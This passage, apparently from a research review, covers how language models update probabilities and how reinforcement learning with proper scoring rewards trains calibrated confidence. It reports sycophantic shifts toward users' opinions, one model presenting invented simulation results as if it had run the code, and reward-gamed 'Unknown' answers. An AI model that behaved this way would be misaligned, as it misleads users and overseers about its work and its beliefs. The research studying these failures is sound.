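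Another comparison better supports the researchers' interpretation. They told the model which type it had judged most likely, then asked for the rating again. This gave the model no information it had not already produced, but it reduced the average error for several models, though the gains were modest and uneven.

The same thing happened in simulated medical conversations, where patients described their symptoms accurately, exaggerated them, played them down or insisted on their own diagnosis. By the middle of the conversation, the strongest models gave the patient's true style a probability of about 0.80, but their errors about how urgent the case was stayed roughly the same as more messages arrived. Naming the inferred style in the question helped several medium and large models.

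Even with accurate patients, the models had error rates of 54% to 95% on "urgent" cases, the middle of the urgency scale, and often classed them as emergencies. All seven models belong to the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families of 2024, and none was a reasoning model, so these results are weak evidence about systems that can work through the second step in writing.

### Opinions and irrelevant passages

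*BayesBench* also used posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Models gave a lower probability that the poster was at fault when they talked with a simulated poster than when they read the same facts neutrally. The larger models lost some of this bias as more facts came out. A bias toward the user is a form of sycophancy, but updating on a user's opinion isn't always sycophantic, because the opinion is evidence if the user knows something relevant.

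Atwell and colleagues try to separate the two with three versions of each question. In the first, nobody gives an opinion. In the second, an unnamed third party expects outcome X, and in the third, the user says "I" expect it. If the opinion is equally informative whoever holds it, any extra shift in the model's answer from the second version to the third comes from who is speaking. The researchers found robust shifts toward the user's view in forecasts of how conversations would end, moral judgments and judgments about what is acceptable in different cultures.

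The comparison assumes that a stranger's opinion is as informative as the user's. Someone asking about their own negotiation probably knows more about it than an unnamed outsider, so a sensible adviser would give their view more weight. On the other hand, Atwell and colleagues point out that quoting only one outside opinion may already hint at what the user thinks. The third-party version would then contain some sycophancy, and the difference between the two versions would understate the total amount.

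Sycophancy can also reduce a model's measured error. In the negotiation example the implied posterior was 0.46:

| | No opinion | User expects a deal | Error before | Error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model that under-updates | 0.38 | 0.45 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| Model that over-updates | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.09 | 0.19 |

The upper model ends up near the correct 0.46 only because it deferred to a user who expected the talks to succeed. If the user had expected them to fail, the same deference would have pushed its estimate further from 0.46. Atwell and colleagues found that the effect of a user's opinion on real models depended on whether they over-updated, and most of those that did made significantly larger errors once the user gave an opinion.

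Under Bayes' rule, irrelevant information should not change a model's confidence in an answer. Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025), in *From Evidence to Belief*, gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o science questions along with a passage that belonged to a different question. GPT-3.5's average confidence fell from 0.85 to 0.71, and GPT-4o's from 0.93 to 0.86. These drops are not clear evidence that the models violated Bayes' rule, because accuracy also fell, from 67% to 53% for GPT-3.5 and from 73% to 70% for GPT-4o. The passage seems to have distracted the models from answers they could otherwise have found, and the lower confidence partly reflected that. The models could also give a different answer with the passage than without it, so the confidence figures before and after may refer to different answers.

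### The information processing gap

Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, found that departures from Bayes' rule often improved a model's answers, contrary to what one would expect.

They treat a model as an information processing rule, an idea from the economist Arnold Zellner. In 1988 Zellner compared the information that goes into an update with the information that comes out. The inputs are the prior π(θ) and the likelihood p(y | θ) of the evidence y. The outputs are the distribution q(θ) that the reasoner reports and the overall probability of the evidence, p(y). Measured in logarithms and averaged over q, the difference is

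$$\Delta=\mathbb{E}_q\bigl[\ln q(\theta)+\ln p(y)\bigr]-\mathbb{E}_q\bigl[\ln \pi(\theta)+\ln p(y\mid\theta)\bigr]=\mathrm{KL}\bigl(q\,\|\,p(\theta\mid y)\bigr)$$

The gap is zero only when q is the Bayesian posterior. In the negotiation example, a model that gives 0.70 when Bayes' rule applied to its own numbers gives 0.46 has a gap of about 0.12. *From Bayes' Rule to Bayes Rules* (2026) points out that Bayes' rule is special here because of how information is measured, and that a framework other than probability leads to a different rule. For someone who already accepts probabilities and logarithmic scores, the gap is a natural measure of self-consistency.

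Chen and colleagues had models take in evidence by several methods. According to Filbry and colleagues, the resulting updates were compared with the product of the model's own stated priors and likelihoods over four fixed hypotheses. Some methods gave nearly Bayesian updates, and others seemed to follow a learned heuristic. The heuristic updates often led to better task performance than applying Bayes' rule exactly to the model's own numbers.

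Bayes' rule is optimal only if the prior and likelihoods are right. For example, a company might have an even chance of being sold when five newspapers report that talks are under way. Such a report is twice as likely if a sale is coming. But all five papers copied one agency story, so they count as only one report, and the correct probability is 2/3. A model that treats the reports as independent uses the wrong likelihood. It doubles the odds five times, which gives 32 to 1, or a probability of about 0.97. The table shows the expected Brier score of this answer and some alternatives.

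| Treatment of the five reports | Probability of a sale | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes' rule, assuming independence | 0.97 | 0.31 |
| Half weight for each report | 0.85 | 0.26 |
| No update | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Bayes' rule, knowing they are copies | 0.67 | 0.22 |

Applying Bayes' rule exactly under the wrong assumption gives the worst answer in the table, worse even than ignoring the news. A model that had learned to discount repeated stories would forecast better as a result, though it would fail the self-consistency test. The error comes from the assumption, since Bayes' rule gives the best answer once the assumption is corrected.

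Forecasting systems have to deal with this problem in practice. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) describes a version of its system that asks a language model how strongly each new item favours "yes" and adds the answer λ to the log odds:

$$\ln\frac{p_t}{1-p_t}=\ln\frac{p_{t-1}}{1-p_{t-1}}+\alpha\,\lambda_t$$

Multiplying likelihoods counts overlapping evidence more than once, so the factor α reduces the weight of each item. The right α is 0.2 for five copies of the same report and 1 for five independent reports, and most real collections of news fall somewhere in between. The paper chose its α on the same questions it used to test the method, so its result for that value probably overstates the method's performance.

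Chen and colleagues conclude that the models' probabilistic picture of the world is misspecified, meaning it doesn't match how the evidence arises. *Implicit Bayesian Inference Is an Insufficient Explanation of Language Model Behaviour* similarly argues that Bayesian inference is the best strategy for in-context learning when prompts resemble the training data, but generally not for other prompts, because the model's assumptions no longer fit.

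Another possible explanation is that a model has learned how often patients with certain symptoms turn out to be ill, and so can give a good posterior directly, but has learned much less about how often healthy people have those symptoms. The likelihoods it gives would then be poor guesses made only in response to the question, and we could learn little from them about how it normally reaches its answers. Under either explanation, a large gap shows that a model's numbers conflict, but not that its final answer is the inaccurate one.

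### Twenty Questions and ProteinWorld

Filbry and colleagues supplied the correct likelihoods so that wrong ones couldn't cause errors. In ProteinWorld, the setting of the Helix-Torsion example, a program generates a new world with invented names and random numbers each time, so a model can't rely on memory. Each world in the main tests had eight proteins and six possible experiments. The prompt contained the prior, every distribution and the results so far, and the model reported a posterior after each of six experiments. The researchers also used Twenty Questions, where the model tries to identify an animal. That game has no exact likelihoods, so they based the reference on the model's own estimates of the answer to each question for each animal.

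Each setting included two comparisons. The first tested the updating alone by comparing the model's beliefs with the correct posterior, calculated from the same results the model had seen. The second tested how bad updates affected performance by comparing the model with a separate reference agent that updated exactly and chose its own questions or experiments. This agent picked those with the highest expected information gain, the average reduction in uncertainty. With eight equally likely animals, a question that splits them four and four gains 1 bit, while a question that is true of only one animal gains an average of 0.54 bits. An agent with the wrong beliefs will misjudge these gains and may waste its turns.

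Without reasoning, all five open models moved far from the correct posterior within a few steps. By the end, the probability they assigned to the true answer was at least 30 percentage points below the reference agent's in both settings. On Twenty Questions, the weaker models ended with almost no probability on the right animal.

Three of the models have a reasoning mode, and it nearly eliminated the error in ProteinWorld. With reasoning, Gemma 4 31B gave the exact answer in the Helix-Torsion example, 0.967 and 0.033, and matched the reference agent over whole runs. In its written reasoning, it listed the hypotheses, calculated each likelihood and normalized the products. The remaining mistakes were arithmetic slips or cases where a model reached its token limit before the last step. The models also used thousands of tokens to recheck results that were already correct, which would be expensive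 in a long investigation.

On Twenty Questions, reasoning also helped all three models, and Gemma 4 31B stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions. This comparison is less controlled because the researchers read the probabilities from the output layer when reasoning was off and from the written answer when it was on. Those two readings often differ for the same model, so some of the improvement may come from the change of method.

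In the harder version of ProteinWorld, an attribute can depend on the square of another, and the experiments are noisy. No formula gives the likelihoods in this case, so the usual solution is Monte Carlo simulation, which draws many random cases and averages the results. Gemini 2.5 Pro set up the problem correctly and correctly chose simulation. It had no way to run a simulation, but it described the sampling and reported results as if it had run one. The table shows its answers in one example.

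| Protein | Exact reference | Reasoning only | Reasoning, simulation forbidden | Reasoning and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronocortin | 0.360 | 0.102 | 0.546 | 0.372 |
| Glycorectin | 0.216 | 0.008 | 0.454 | 0.214 |
| Luminase | 0.162 | 0.043 | 0.000 | 0.148 |
| Somatoplexin | 0.261 | 0.847 | 0.000 | 0.266 |

The invented results put 85% on a protein whose correct probability is 26%. When the researchers told the model not to simulate, it reasoned from the average value of each attribute, ignoring the variation around it, and so gave zero probability to two proteins whose correct probabilities total 42%. Under Bayes' rule, no later evidence can raise a probability of zero, so this would be the more damaging mistake in a real investigation. In the same situation, Gemma 4 31B noticed that it couldn't run code and went straight to rough approximations instead of inventing a simulation.

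Given a Python environment, Gemini wrote a correct program that drew a million samples for each protein. Its posterior and its performance over whole runs both came close to the reference. Filbry and colleagues take this as a sign that models with the right tools could already handle complicated updates in scientific work.

That conclusion goes somewhat beyond the experiments. In ProteinWorld, the prompt states every distribution, so the model only has to recognize a textbook problem and calculate. A scientist usually has to decide which hypotheses to consider and how probable a result would be under each, and the models in the study by Chen and colleagues seem to have gotten these probabilities wrong. Reasoning and code make the calculation exact, but the answer would still be wrong if, for example, the model hadn't noticed that the five newspaper reports were copies.

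### Weighing evidence and choosing it

Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning aligns language models to human cognition*, compared models with people on a game that separates interpreting evidence from choosing what to observe. One of four buttons shows red 90% of the time, and the others show red half the time. The player presses buttons for 2 to 15 rounds, without knowing how many there will be, and up to three buttons are unavailable in each round. The player then names the biased button.

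Each button starts with a 1/4 probability of being the biased one. A red result multiplies the odds that the pressed button is biased by 0.9/0.5, or 1.8, and a green one multiplies them by 0.1/0.5, or 0.2. One red raises a button's probability from 25% to about 38%, and three reds raise it to 66%. A green result is stronger evidence than a red one, which someone counting only reds would miss. A single green after those three reds brings the probability back down to 28%.

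The researchers split each player's shortfall into two parts. Inference loss is how much more often the player would have won by naming the button that was most probable given the results they had seen. Sampling loss is the rest of the shortfall, measured against a reference agent that also chose well which buttons to sample. No simple formula gives the best sampling strategy, so the researchers trained the reference agent with reinforcement learning.

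The 46 people who completed the study played 100 games each and won about 61% of them. The best model, GPT-5 mini, did about as well, and the top quarter of the people did about seven points better. More reasoning greatly reduced the models' inference loss but had only a modest effect on sampling. The strongest reasoning models interpreted the results at least as well as people did. The best models chose buttons almost as well as the lower three quarters of participants, but the most skilled people remained clearly ahead.

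Inference loss predicted a model's overall performance almost perfectly (r = −0.99), while sampling loss was a weaker predictor (r = −0.47). The weaker correlation doesn't show that sampling matters little, because the models all sampled about equally badly. Since the two losses add up to the whole shortfall, nearly all the differences between models had to come from inference. The models also sometimes picked unavailable buttons, more often while sampling than in the final choice, which may account for some of the sampling loss.

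Poor choices matter less in ProteinWorld than in the button game, which may be why Gemma 4 31B with reasoning matched an agent that chose its experiments well there. ProteinWorld offers six experiments and six turns. In the simple version, each experiment reveals an exact value, so a player has no reason to repeat one and, without repeats, will have run all six by the end. A poor order can slow the player down but can't change the final evidence. In the button game, pressing a button that is already unlikely wastes a press, and the game may end on the next round.

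## Can reward for honest probabilities make a model calibrated?

Reasoning and code help a model calculate with probabilities stated in the prompt, but most questions don't state any. The model then has to estimate how likely its answer is to be right, and ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't reward accurate estimates. When the reward depends only on whether the answer is correct, a wrong answer gets the same reward whether the model states 99% confidence or 10%. One model that Damani and colleagues trained this way got 63% of its questions right, with an ECE of 0.37 and an AUROC of 0.50. It would have had the same scores if it had stated 100% every time. The obvious remedy is to make the reward depend on the stated confidence too.

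### A reward for the answer and the confidence

Damani and colleagues call their method reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). The model writes an answer and a confidence q. If a is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

$$R=a-(q-a)^2$$

At a confidence of 0.9, a right answer earns 0.99 and a wrong one −0.81. If the answer has a probability p of being right, the expected reward is

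$$\mathbb{E}[R]=p-p(1-q)^2-(1-p)q^2=p^2-(q-p)^2$$

The last term is zero only when q = p, so an honest report is best whichever answer the model gives. An honest report earns p² on average, which grows with p, so the model also does best to give the answer most likely to be right. If p = 0.6, reporting 0.6 earns 0.36 on average, while reporting 1 earns 0.2. Switching to an answer with a 30% chance of being right would earn at most 0.09 on average.

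The Brier penalty alone would not have this effect. An honest report at p = 0.6 would earn −0.24 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence would earn 0. The 1 point for correctness removes this incentive to answer wrongly, but only because the Brier penalty is small enough. If the logarithmic score, which has no lower limit, replaced the Brier penalty, an honest report at p = 0.5 would earn 0.5 + ln 0.5, or about −0.19. Honest attempts would earn less than a deliberately wrong answer whenever p is below about 0.65.

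### Rewards that favour wrong answers

*On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) works out which rewards are safe, meaning that a better chance of being right never lowers the expected reward. Let f(c) be the reward for a right answer at confidence c, and g(c) the reward for a wrong one. An honest model with a chance c of being right expects c f(c) + (1 − c) g(c). If the reward is proper, the slope of this expression is f(c) − g(c), so the reward is safe if f(c) is never less than g(c). The difference is smallest at zero confidence, where RLCR gives 0 for both. Doubling the Brier penalty would make the reward at zero confidence −1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so the reward would be unsafe even though it is bounded. The expected reward for an honest attempt would then be negative whenever c is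 between 0 and one half.

The researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with each of these rewards to see whether models exploit them. The table shows its accuracy on three of the datasets.

| Reward | BigMath, hard | DeepMath, easy | HotpotQA-Modified, easy | HotpotQA-Modified, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 32% | 53% | 63% | 21% |
| RLCR | 31% | 51% | 63% | 20% |
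| Correctness, doubled Brier penalty | 32% | 0% | 53% | 10% |
| Correctness, log score | 27% | 0% | 20% | 2% |
| Brier penalty only | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

With the unsafe rewards, the model sometimes gave up and wrote "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. This could be sensible on questions it would probably get wrong, and on HotpotQA-Modified its accuracy fell proportionally more on the hard questions. But on DeepMath it gave up more often than the reward justified. With the doubled penalty, giving up earns more reward on average only when the chance of success is below one half. The model trained for correctness alone got 53% of the easy questions right, so at least some of them were worth attempting. The same reward did almost no harm on BigMath, so knowing that an incentive makes this failure possible isn't enough to predict when it will happen.

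Tan and colleagues also connect these rewards to the quiz that Kalai and colleagues proposed, in which a right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) for a stated threshold t. Imagine a model that takes this quiz at every threshold at once, answering when t is below its confidence q and abstaining otherwise. If each threshold has weight 2(1 − t), the totals are

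$$\int_0^q 2(1-t)\,dt=1-(1-q)^2\quad\text{if right,}\qquad -\int_0^q 2t\,dt=-q^2\quad\text{if wrong}$$

These are the RLCR rewards. A single stated probability therefore replaces a series of decisions about whether to abstain. Other weights give other safe rewards, some of which penalize overconfidence more than underconfidence. In most of the experiments, the trained models' average bias shifted in the direction the theory predicts.

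### Familiar and unfamiliar questions

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of those paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so the model often lacked the information it needed. They then tested the model on HotpotQA and six other datasets covering trivia, common sense, science and maths.

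| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | Other datasets, accuracy | Other datasets, ECE | Other datasets, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Correctness only, separate classifier for confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

On HotpotQA, RLCR nearly eliminated the expected calibration error (ECE) and lowered accuracy by less than a percentage point. This is a real success, but a smaller one than the ECE suggests. A model with the same accuracy that always stated 62% confidence would also have an ECE near zero, with a Brier score of 0.235. RLCR's Brier score was slightly better, at 0.21, so the model had learned something about which of its answers were right, but not much.

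On the other datasets, the calibration error was 0.21, less than half that of ordinary training but seven times the error on HotpotQA. On kinds of questions it hadn't trained on, such a model could easily give 80% confidence to an answer with a 60% chance of being right. The separate classifier, a second 7-billion-parameter model trained to predict whether answers were right, had nearly the same calibration error but was much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones.

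RLCR also prompts the model to analyze its uncertainty before it states a confidence. Adding that prompt to the model trained only for correctness reduced its ECE on HotpotQA from 0.37 to 0.34. Removing the analysis from the RLCR model raised its ECE from 0.03 to 0.09. So most of the improvement came from the reward, not from asking the model to analyze its uncertainty.

RLCR training on maths gave similar results. ECE was 0.10 on maths problems, compared with 0.26 after ordinary training, but it was 0.25 on other subjects. When a short round of supervised training on written uncertainty analyses preceded RLCR, ECE on other subjects fell to 0.18, but accuracy on them also fell, from 51% to 44%.

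### Confidence before and after reasoning

A model has more evidence about its answer after working through a problem than before. *CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) therefore trains it to state two probabilities. The first, stated before the reasoning, estimates how often the model would solve the problem. The second, stated after the reasoning, estimates how likely its answer is to be right. During training, the model attempts each problem several times. If six of ten attempts succeed, the target for the first probability is 0.6 in all ten, while the target for the second is 1 in the six successes and 0 in the four failures.

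The first number was hard to train alongside the other rewards. It varied little between attempts at the same problem, so it had little effect on which attempts the training strengthened, and the estimates ended up taking only a handful of values. The researchers solved this by training the first number alone for the first 400 of the 500 steps in their 7-billion-parameter model.

On maths problems like those in training, that model's second number had an ECE of 0.028, against 0.092 for RLCR. In a 30-billion-parameter model, RLCR was nearly as good, at 0.029 against 0.022. The researchers chose the best checkpoint of each method using these same test problems, so all four figures are somewhat too low.

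CALIBER made more difference on unfamiliar questions. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the larger model's ECE was 0.025 with CALIBER and 0.130 with RLCR. The ECE rose to 0.143 when Finlay and colleagues swapped CALIBER's two targets, so matching each number to the information available to the model at that point seems to matter. On SimpleQA, a set of obscure factual questions, the larger model got 5% right and had an ECE of 0.40, so its average confidence must have been between 35% and 45%.

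The reasoning changes the second number, but not by much. On unfamiliar questions, the smaller model's confidence rose by an average of 5 percentage points when its answer was right and fell by 3.6 when it was wrong.

### Caution on changed data

*RL-ARC* (Lee and Lee, 2026) addresses overconfidence on unfamiliar questions by having the model rate its reasoning as well as its answer. It subtracts a penalty from the RLCR reward. When the answer is right, the penalty is for any difference between the two ratings. When the answer is wrong, it is for rating the reasoning highly. The table shows averages over six datasets that differ from the maths problems used in training.

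| Model | Training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Correctness only | 47.6% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | RLCR | 46.0% | 0.20 | 0.54 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | RL-ARC | 47.3% | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| Qwen3-8B | Correctness only | 47.2% | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| Qwen3-8B | RLCR | 51.0% | 0.22 | 0.66 |
| Qwen3-8B | RL-ARC | 51.6% | 0.17 | 0.69 |

Part of the gain may come from a general push toward lower numbers, because the added penalties mean that the reward is no longer proper. If both penalties have a weight of 1 and an answer has a 50% chance of being right, the model maximizes its expected reward by stating 40%. This bias helps an overconfident model but would hurt one that was already calibrated. The results for Qwen2.5-7B support this reading. Its ECE fell while its AUROC stayed at 0.54, so its stated probabilities matched its accuracy more closely overall, but it got no better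 at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. Qwen3-8B's AUROC did improve slightly.

### Several answers at once

RLCR trains a model to give one answer, but a doctor who suspects tuberculosis usually considers other diagnoses too. In *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to write three different answers in one reply, each with its own probability. The reward is the number of right answers minus the average Brier penalty. For one patient, the model gave tuberculosis a probability of 0.40, pneumonia 0.30 and bronchitis 0.30.

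On a dataset of medical cases with several acceptable diagnoses, the new model's sets of three contained an average of 0.77 correct ones. Three separate samples from a model trained with ordinary RLCR contained an average of 0.65 and used almost three times as many tokens. Calibration for whole sets also improved. But the new model's first answer was right only 43% of the time, compared with 55% for the ordinary RLCR model.

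For questions with only one right answer, the training also penalizes probabilities that add up to more than 1. This directly encourages one kind of coherence, whereas RLCR has no such incentive. After RLCR training on HotpotQA, the model's confidences in rival answers to a question, taken from separate samples, added up to about 1. On unfamiliar datasets they often added up to more than 1, although the totals were closer to 1 than after ordinary training.

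### Training decision models directly

TypeSafe calls its method for training the decision model Jev "reinforcement learning for calibrated decisions" but has not published it. Antunes, Schmith and colleagues (2026), in *Narrow Decision Models*, analyse an open imitation. The model gives each option a probability p_a, and the program samples one option in proportion to these probabilities. The reward is c_a − p_a, where c_a is 1 if the option is right and 0 otherwise. An option with a probability of 0.7 earns 0.3 when right and −0.7 when wrong, which averages to zero if it is right 70% of the time. The expected training update is

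$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim p}\bigl[(c_a-p_a)\,\nabla\ln p_a\bigr]=-\tfrac12\,\nabla\sum_a(p_a-c_a)^2$$

where ∇ is the slope with respect to the model's parameters. The right-hand side is half the update from minimizing the Brier score directly. When the correct option is known, sampling only adds noise, so Antunes and colleagues, who work for the software company Softplan, apply the Brier and logarithmic scores without reinforcement learning. Sampling is useful when the only feedback concerns the option chosen. For example, a misrouted letter shows that one department was wrong but not which was right.

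Their small model was still overconfident. On multiple-choice questions from synthetic data it had not trained on, its average confidence was 86.5% and its accuracy 67.8%, for an ECE of 0.188. The researchers later reduced the ECE to 0.033 by adjusting the softmax temperature on separate questions, but the same adjustment made the model's probabilities worse on public datasets. A proper score rewards suitable confidence on the training examples, so a model that has learned them almost perfectly should be very confident about them. The score does not prevent that confidence from carrying over to new cases.

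### Training on resolved forecasts

There are nearly unlimited questions to ask about future events, and their answers are uncertain. Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 10,000 questions from the prediction market Polymarket and 100,000 generated automatically. The model read news headlines from before a chosen date, stated a probability, and received the negative Brier score as its reward. It saw the questions in chronological order, and each only once because repeating them would have let it memorize outcomes.

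The first version, trained with standard GRPO, became very overconfident. GRPO compares several forecasts for the same question by subtracting their average reward from each reward and dividing by the spread of the rewards, and this division causes the overconfidence. Suppose an event has a 20% chance and the sampled forecasts cluster around 20%. A small change in the forecast affects the Brier score about four times as much if the event happens as if it doesn't, which offsets the event being four times less likely to happen than not. Dividing by the spread removes this difference in size, so the more common outcome dominates training.

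Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaBet*, derive the general formula. If q_k is the true probability of outcome k and σ_k the spread of rewards when k happens, the training moves forecasts toward

$$\tilde q_k=\frac{q_k/\sigma_k}{\sum_j q_j/\sigma_j}$$

In the example, the odds become 0.2/0.8 to 0.8/0.2, or 1 to 16, so the target is about 6%. As the forecasts fall toward 6%, the target falls further. With standard GRPO, 39% of the 14-billion-parameter model's forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, and some were exactly 0 or 1. Without the division, 8% were that extreme.

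The next table gives results for the corrected training and for a later experiment by Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*. The later experiment trained the open model GPT-OSS-120B on 7,076 questions about news events, using a different proper score each time. The two experiments used different questions, so scores are comparable only within an experiment.

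| Questions | Forecaster | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,265 from Polymarket | 14B model before training | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| | Trained model, seven forecasts combined | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| | OpenAI o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| | Market price | 0.151 | 0.043 |
| 965 about news events | GPT-OSS-120B before training | 0.186 | 0.110 |
| | Trained with Brier reward | 0.165 | 0.057 |
| | Trained with logarithmic reward | 0.165 | 0.043 |

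In the 2025 experiment, the small model beat o1, then a leading model, partly because it combined seven forecasts. A single forecast from a version trained only on the Polymarket questions scored 0.199. The market still scored far better than both. In the 2026 experiment, all five proper scores improved the model, but one that concentrates on errors near 50% reduced ECE only to 0.095. Honest reporting is optimal under all five, but they reinforce different forecasts when training is limited. Most of the comparison uses one training run per score, so the small differences are uncertain.

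These models read news selected for them. Ye and colleagues also train their agent to search for news. The agent, built on the open model GLM-4.5-Air, searches a dated news archive, reads articles, runs code and forecasts the same event on several dates. They divide its shortfall into an information gap and a reporting gap. If all the available news supports a probability of 80% but the articles the agent found support only 60%, the difference is an information gap. If the agent then reports 70%, the difference between 60% and 70% is a reporting gap.

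Training reduced the agent's Brier score from 0.731 to 0.626 on the Forecast-Dojo benchmark and from 0.612 to 0.528 on the FutureX benchmark. These scores add up the errors over all possible outcomes, so they are not comparable with those in the table. On Forecast-Dojo, the untrained agent did only slightly better than giving every outcome the same probability, which scores 0.771.

An agent that can search the web may find the outcome instead of predicting it. To prevent this, *Do Your Own Research* (2026) blocks prediction-market sites, removes pages dated after the forecast, and has another model check what remains. *FutureWorld* (2026) avoids the problem by training on events that haven't happened yet and giving the reward once they resolve. An agent could also score well by copying the market. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) therefore reports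 how much an agent's Brier score improves on that of the market price at the same moment, so an agent that copied the price would get zero.

### Beliefs about the world or reports about the model

In RLCR, the model states the probability that its own answer is right. Once it has answered "Paris", this probability should equal its credence that the answer is Paris, so a report about its accuracy can also express a belief about the world. But the reward doesn't depend on how the model arrives at the number. The model could learn that it gets about 40% of obscure trivia questions right and write 40% beside all of them, without considering whether each answer is plausible. The first number in CALIBER is explicitly a prediction about the model, so the correct value could change with the sampling temperature even if the facts in question stayed the same.

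Forecasting rewards seem to train beliefs about the world more directly, because the forecast is the probability of an event rather than of the model's own success. But a model can still improve its score by correcting a general bias. Only 28.5% of the events in the 2026 test set happened, and training shifted many forecasts toward lower probabilities. Lowering every forecast in the same way would improve calibration without adding any knowledge about particular events, and it would leave AUROC unchanged. AUROC rose with the Brier reward, but only from 0.725 to 0.751. A statistical model of the errors attributes much of the gain from the Brier reward to better information, and more of the gain from the logarithmic reward to less random variation between forecasts.

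The agent from Ye and colleagues provides stronger evidence of learning about the world. The researchers gave the trained and untrained versions each other's search results and found that training had improved both the search and the probabilities the agent drew from the results. Adjusting the final probability could not have made the agent find more relevant articles.

The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) calls for comparing training on proper scores with a separate calibrator, a program that corrects a model's probabilities afterwards, using the same model, data and computing budget. If the calibrator did equally well, the training would have taught the model little beyond a better way to report the information it already had. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) examines whether, after calibration training, a probe of the model's internal states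 can still find information about correctness that the model leaves out of its stated confidence.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that models are more confident in an answer when it appears as their own. Another test could measure this gap in a model trained with RLCR. If the gap were still large, that would suggest the model had learned to predict its own success rate instead of judging the answer.

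## Can a model be taught to update by Bayes' rule?

Rewards for calibrated confidence are based on the probability a model states, but they don't show it how to revise that probability as evidence arrives. A more direct method is to write a program that updates exactly by Bayes' rule, record what it does in many examples, and fine-tune a language model to imitate it. *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025) calls this Bayesian teaching and tests it on a task simple enough for a program to compute the exact updates.

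### The flight task

The model acts as a booking assistant for a simulated user. In each of five rounds, it sees the departure time, duration, number of stops and price of three flights, and recommends one. The user then says which flight they prefer but not why, so the model has to infer their tastes from their choices. After each round, the researchers test the model on 100 new sets of three flights without telling it the answers.

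Every user has a weight θ for each feature, which can be −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1. A weight of −1 on price, for example, means a strong preference for cheap flights. There are 5⁴ = 625 combinations, and leaving out the user who cares about nothing gives 624 users. If φ lists a flight's features, each scaled from 0 to 1, the user chooses the flight o with the highest reward,

$$r(o;\theta)=\sum_{j=1}^{4}\theta_j\,\phi_j(o)$$

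and breaks ties at random.

Suppose price is the only feature, and a user may prefer cheap flights, prefer expensive ones or not care. The program starts with a prior credence of 1/3 in each possibility. The user picks the cheapest of three flights. Someone who prefers cheap flights would certainly do this, someone indifferent would do it a third of the time, and someone who prefers expensive flights never would. Multiplying the priors by these likelihoods gives 1/3, 1/9 and 0. Dividing by the total, 4/9, gives posteriors of 3/4, 1/4 and 0. If the user also picks the cheapest flight in the next round, the credence that they prefer cheap flights rises to 9/10.

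With four features, a single choice is harder to interpret, since someone who takes a cheap early flight may care about the price, the departure time or both. The program assigns a probability to each of the 624 possible users being the one it is serving, and updates all of these probabilities after every choice. To recommend a flight, it averages the users' feature weights in proportion to their probabilities and picks the flight with the highest reward under that average. Its recommendation matches the user's choice 58% of the time after one round and 81% after five.

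A system could in principle beat the program's 81%, which Qiu and colleagues describe as the best performance any system could achieve. The program's updating is exact, but it recommends the flight with the highest expected reward, while the test measures how often the recommendation matches the user's choice. Suppose a user is equally likely to care only about price or only about duration. Flight A is the cheapest and slowest, B is the fastest and most expensive, and C scores 0.6 on both features, where the best flight scores 1 and the worst 0. The expected rewards are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.6, so the program recommends C, which this user would never choose. Such conflicts may be rare.

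### Models and people without special training

Random guessing would be right 33% of the time.

| | After one round | After five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 37% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 37% | 40% |
| Llama 3 8B | 36% | 38% |
| Llama 3 70B | 45% | 58% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37% | 37% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 42% | 49% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 40% | 42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 51% |
| People | 39% | 47% |
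| Bayesian program | 58% | 81% |

Five of the eight models gained three points or less after the first round. Llama 3 70B gained 13 points. The 720 people who played the assistant for 48 of the simulated users gained less than that, and they often resorted to a simple rule, such as always choosing the cheapest flight.

In follow-up tests, Gemma 2 9B's accuracy stayed between 36% and 39% when the researchers asked it to think step by step, described the flights with plain numbers, or extended the conversation to 30 rounds. Accuracy was still only 38% when the prompt described the program's conclusions about the user. But it rose to 48% when Gemma rated the user's preferences and the program's decision rule chose the flight from those ratings. Some of Gemma's difficulty therefore lay in turning beliefs into recommendations, a weakness *BayesBench* also found with film ratings.

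### Learning from guesses and learning from answers

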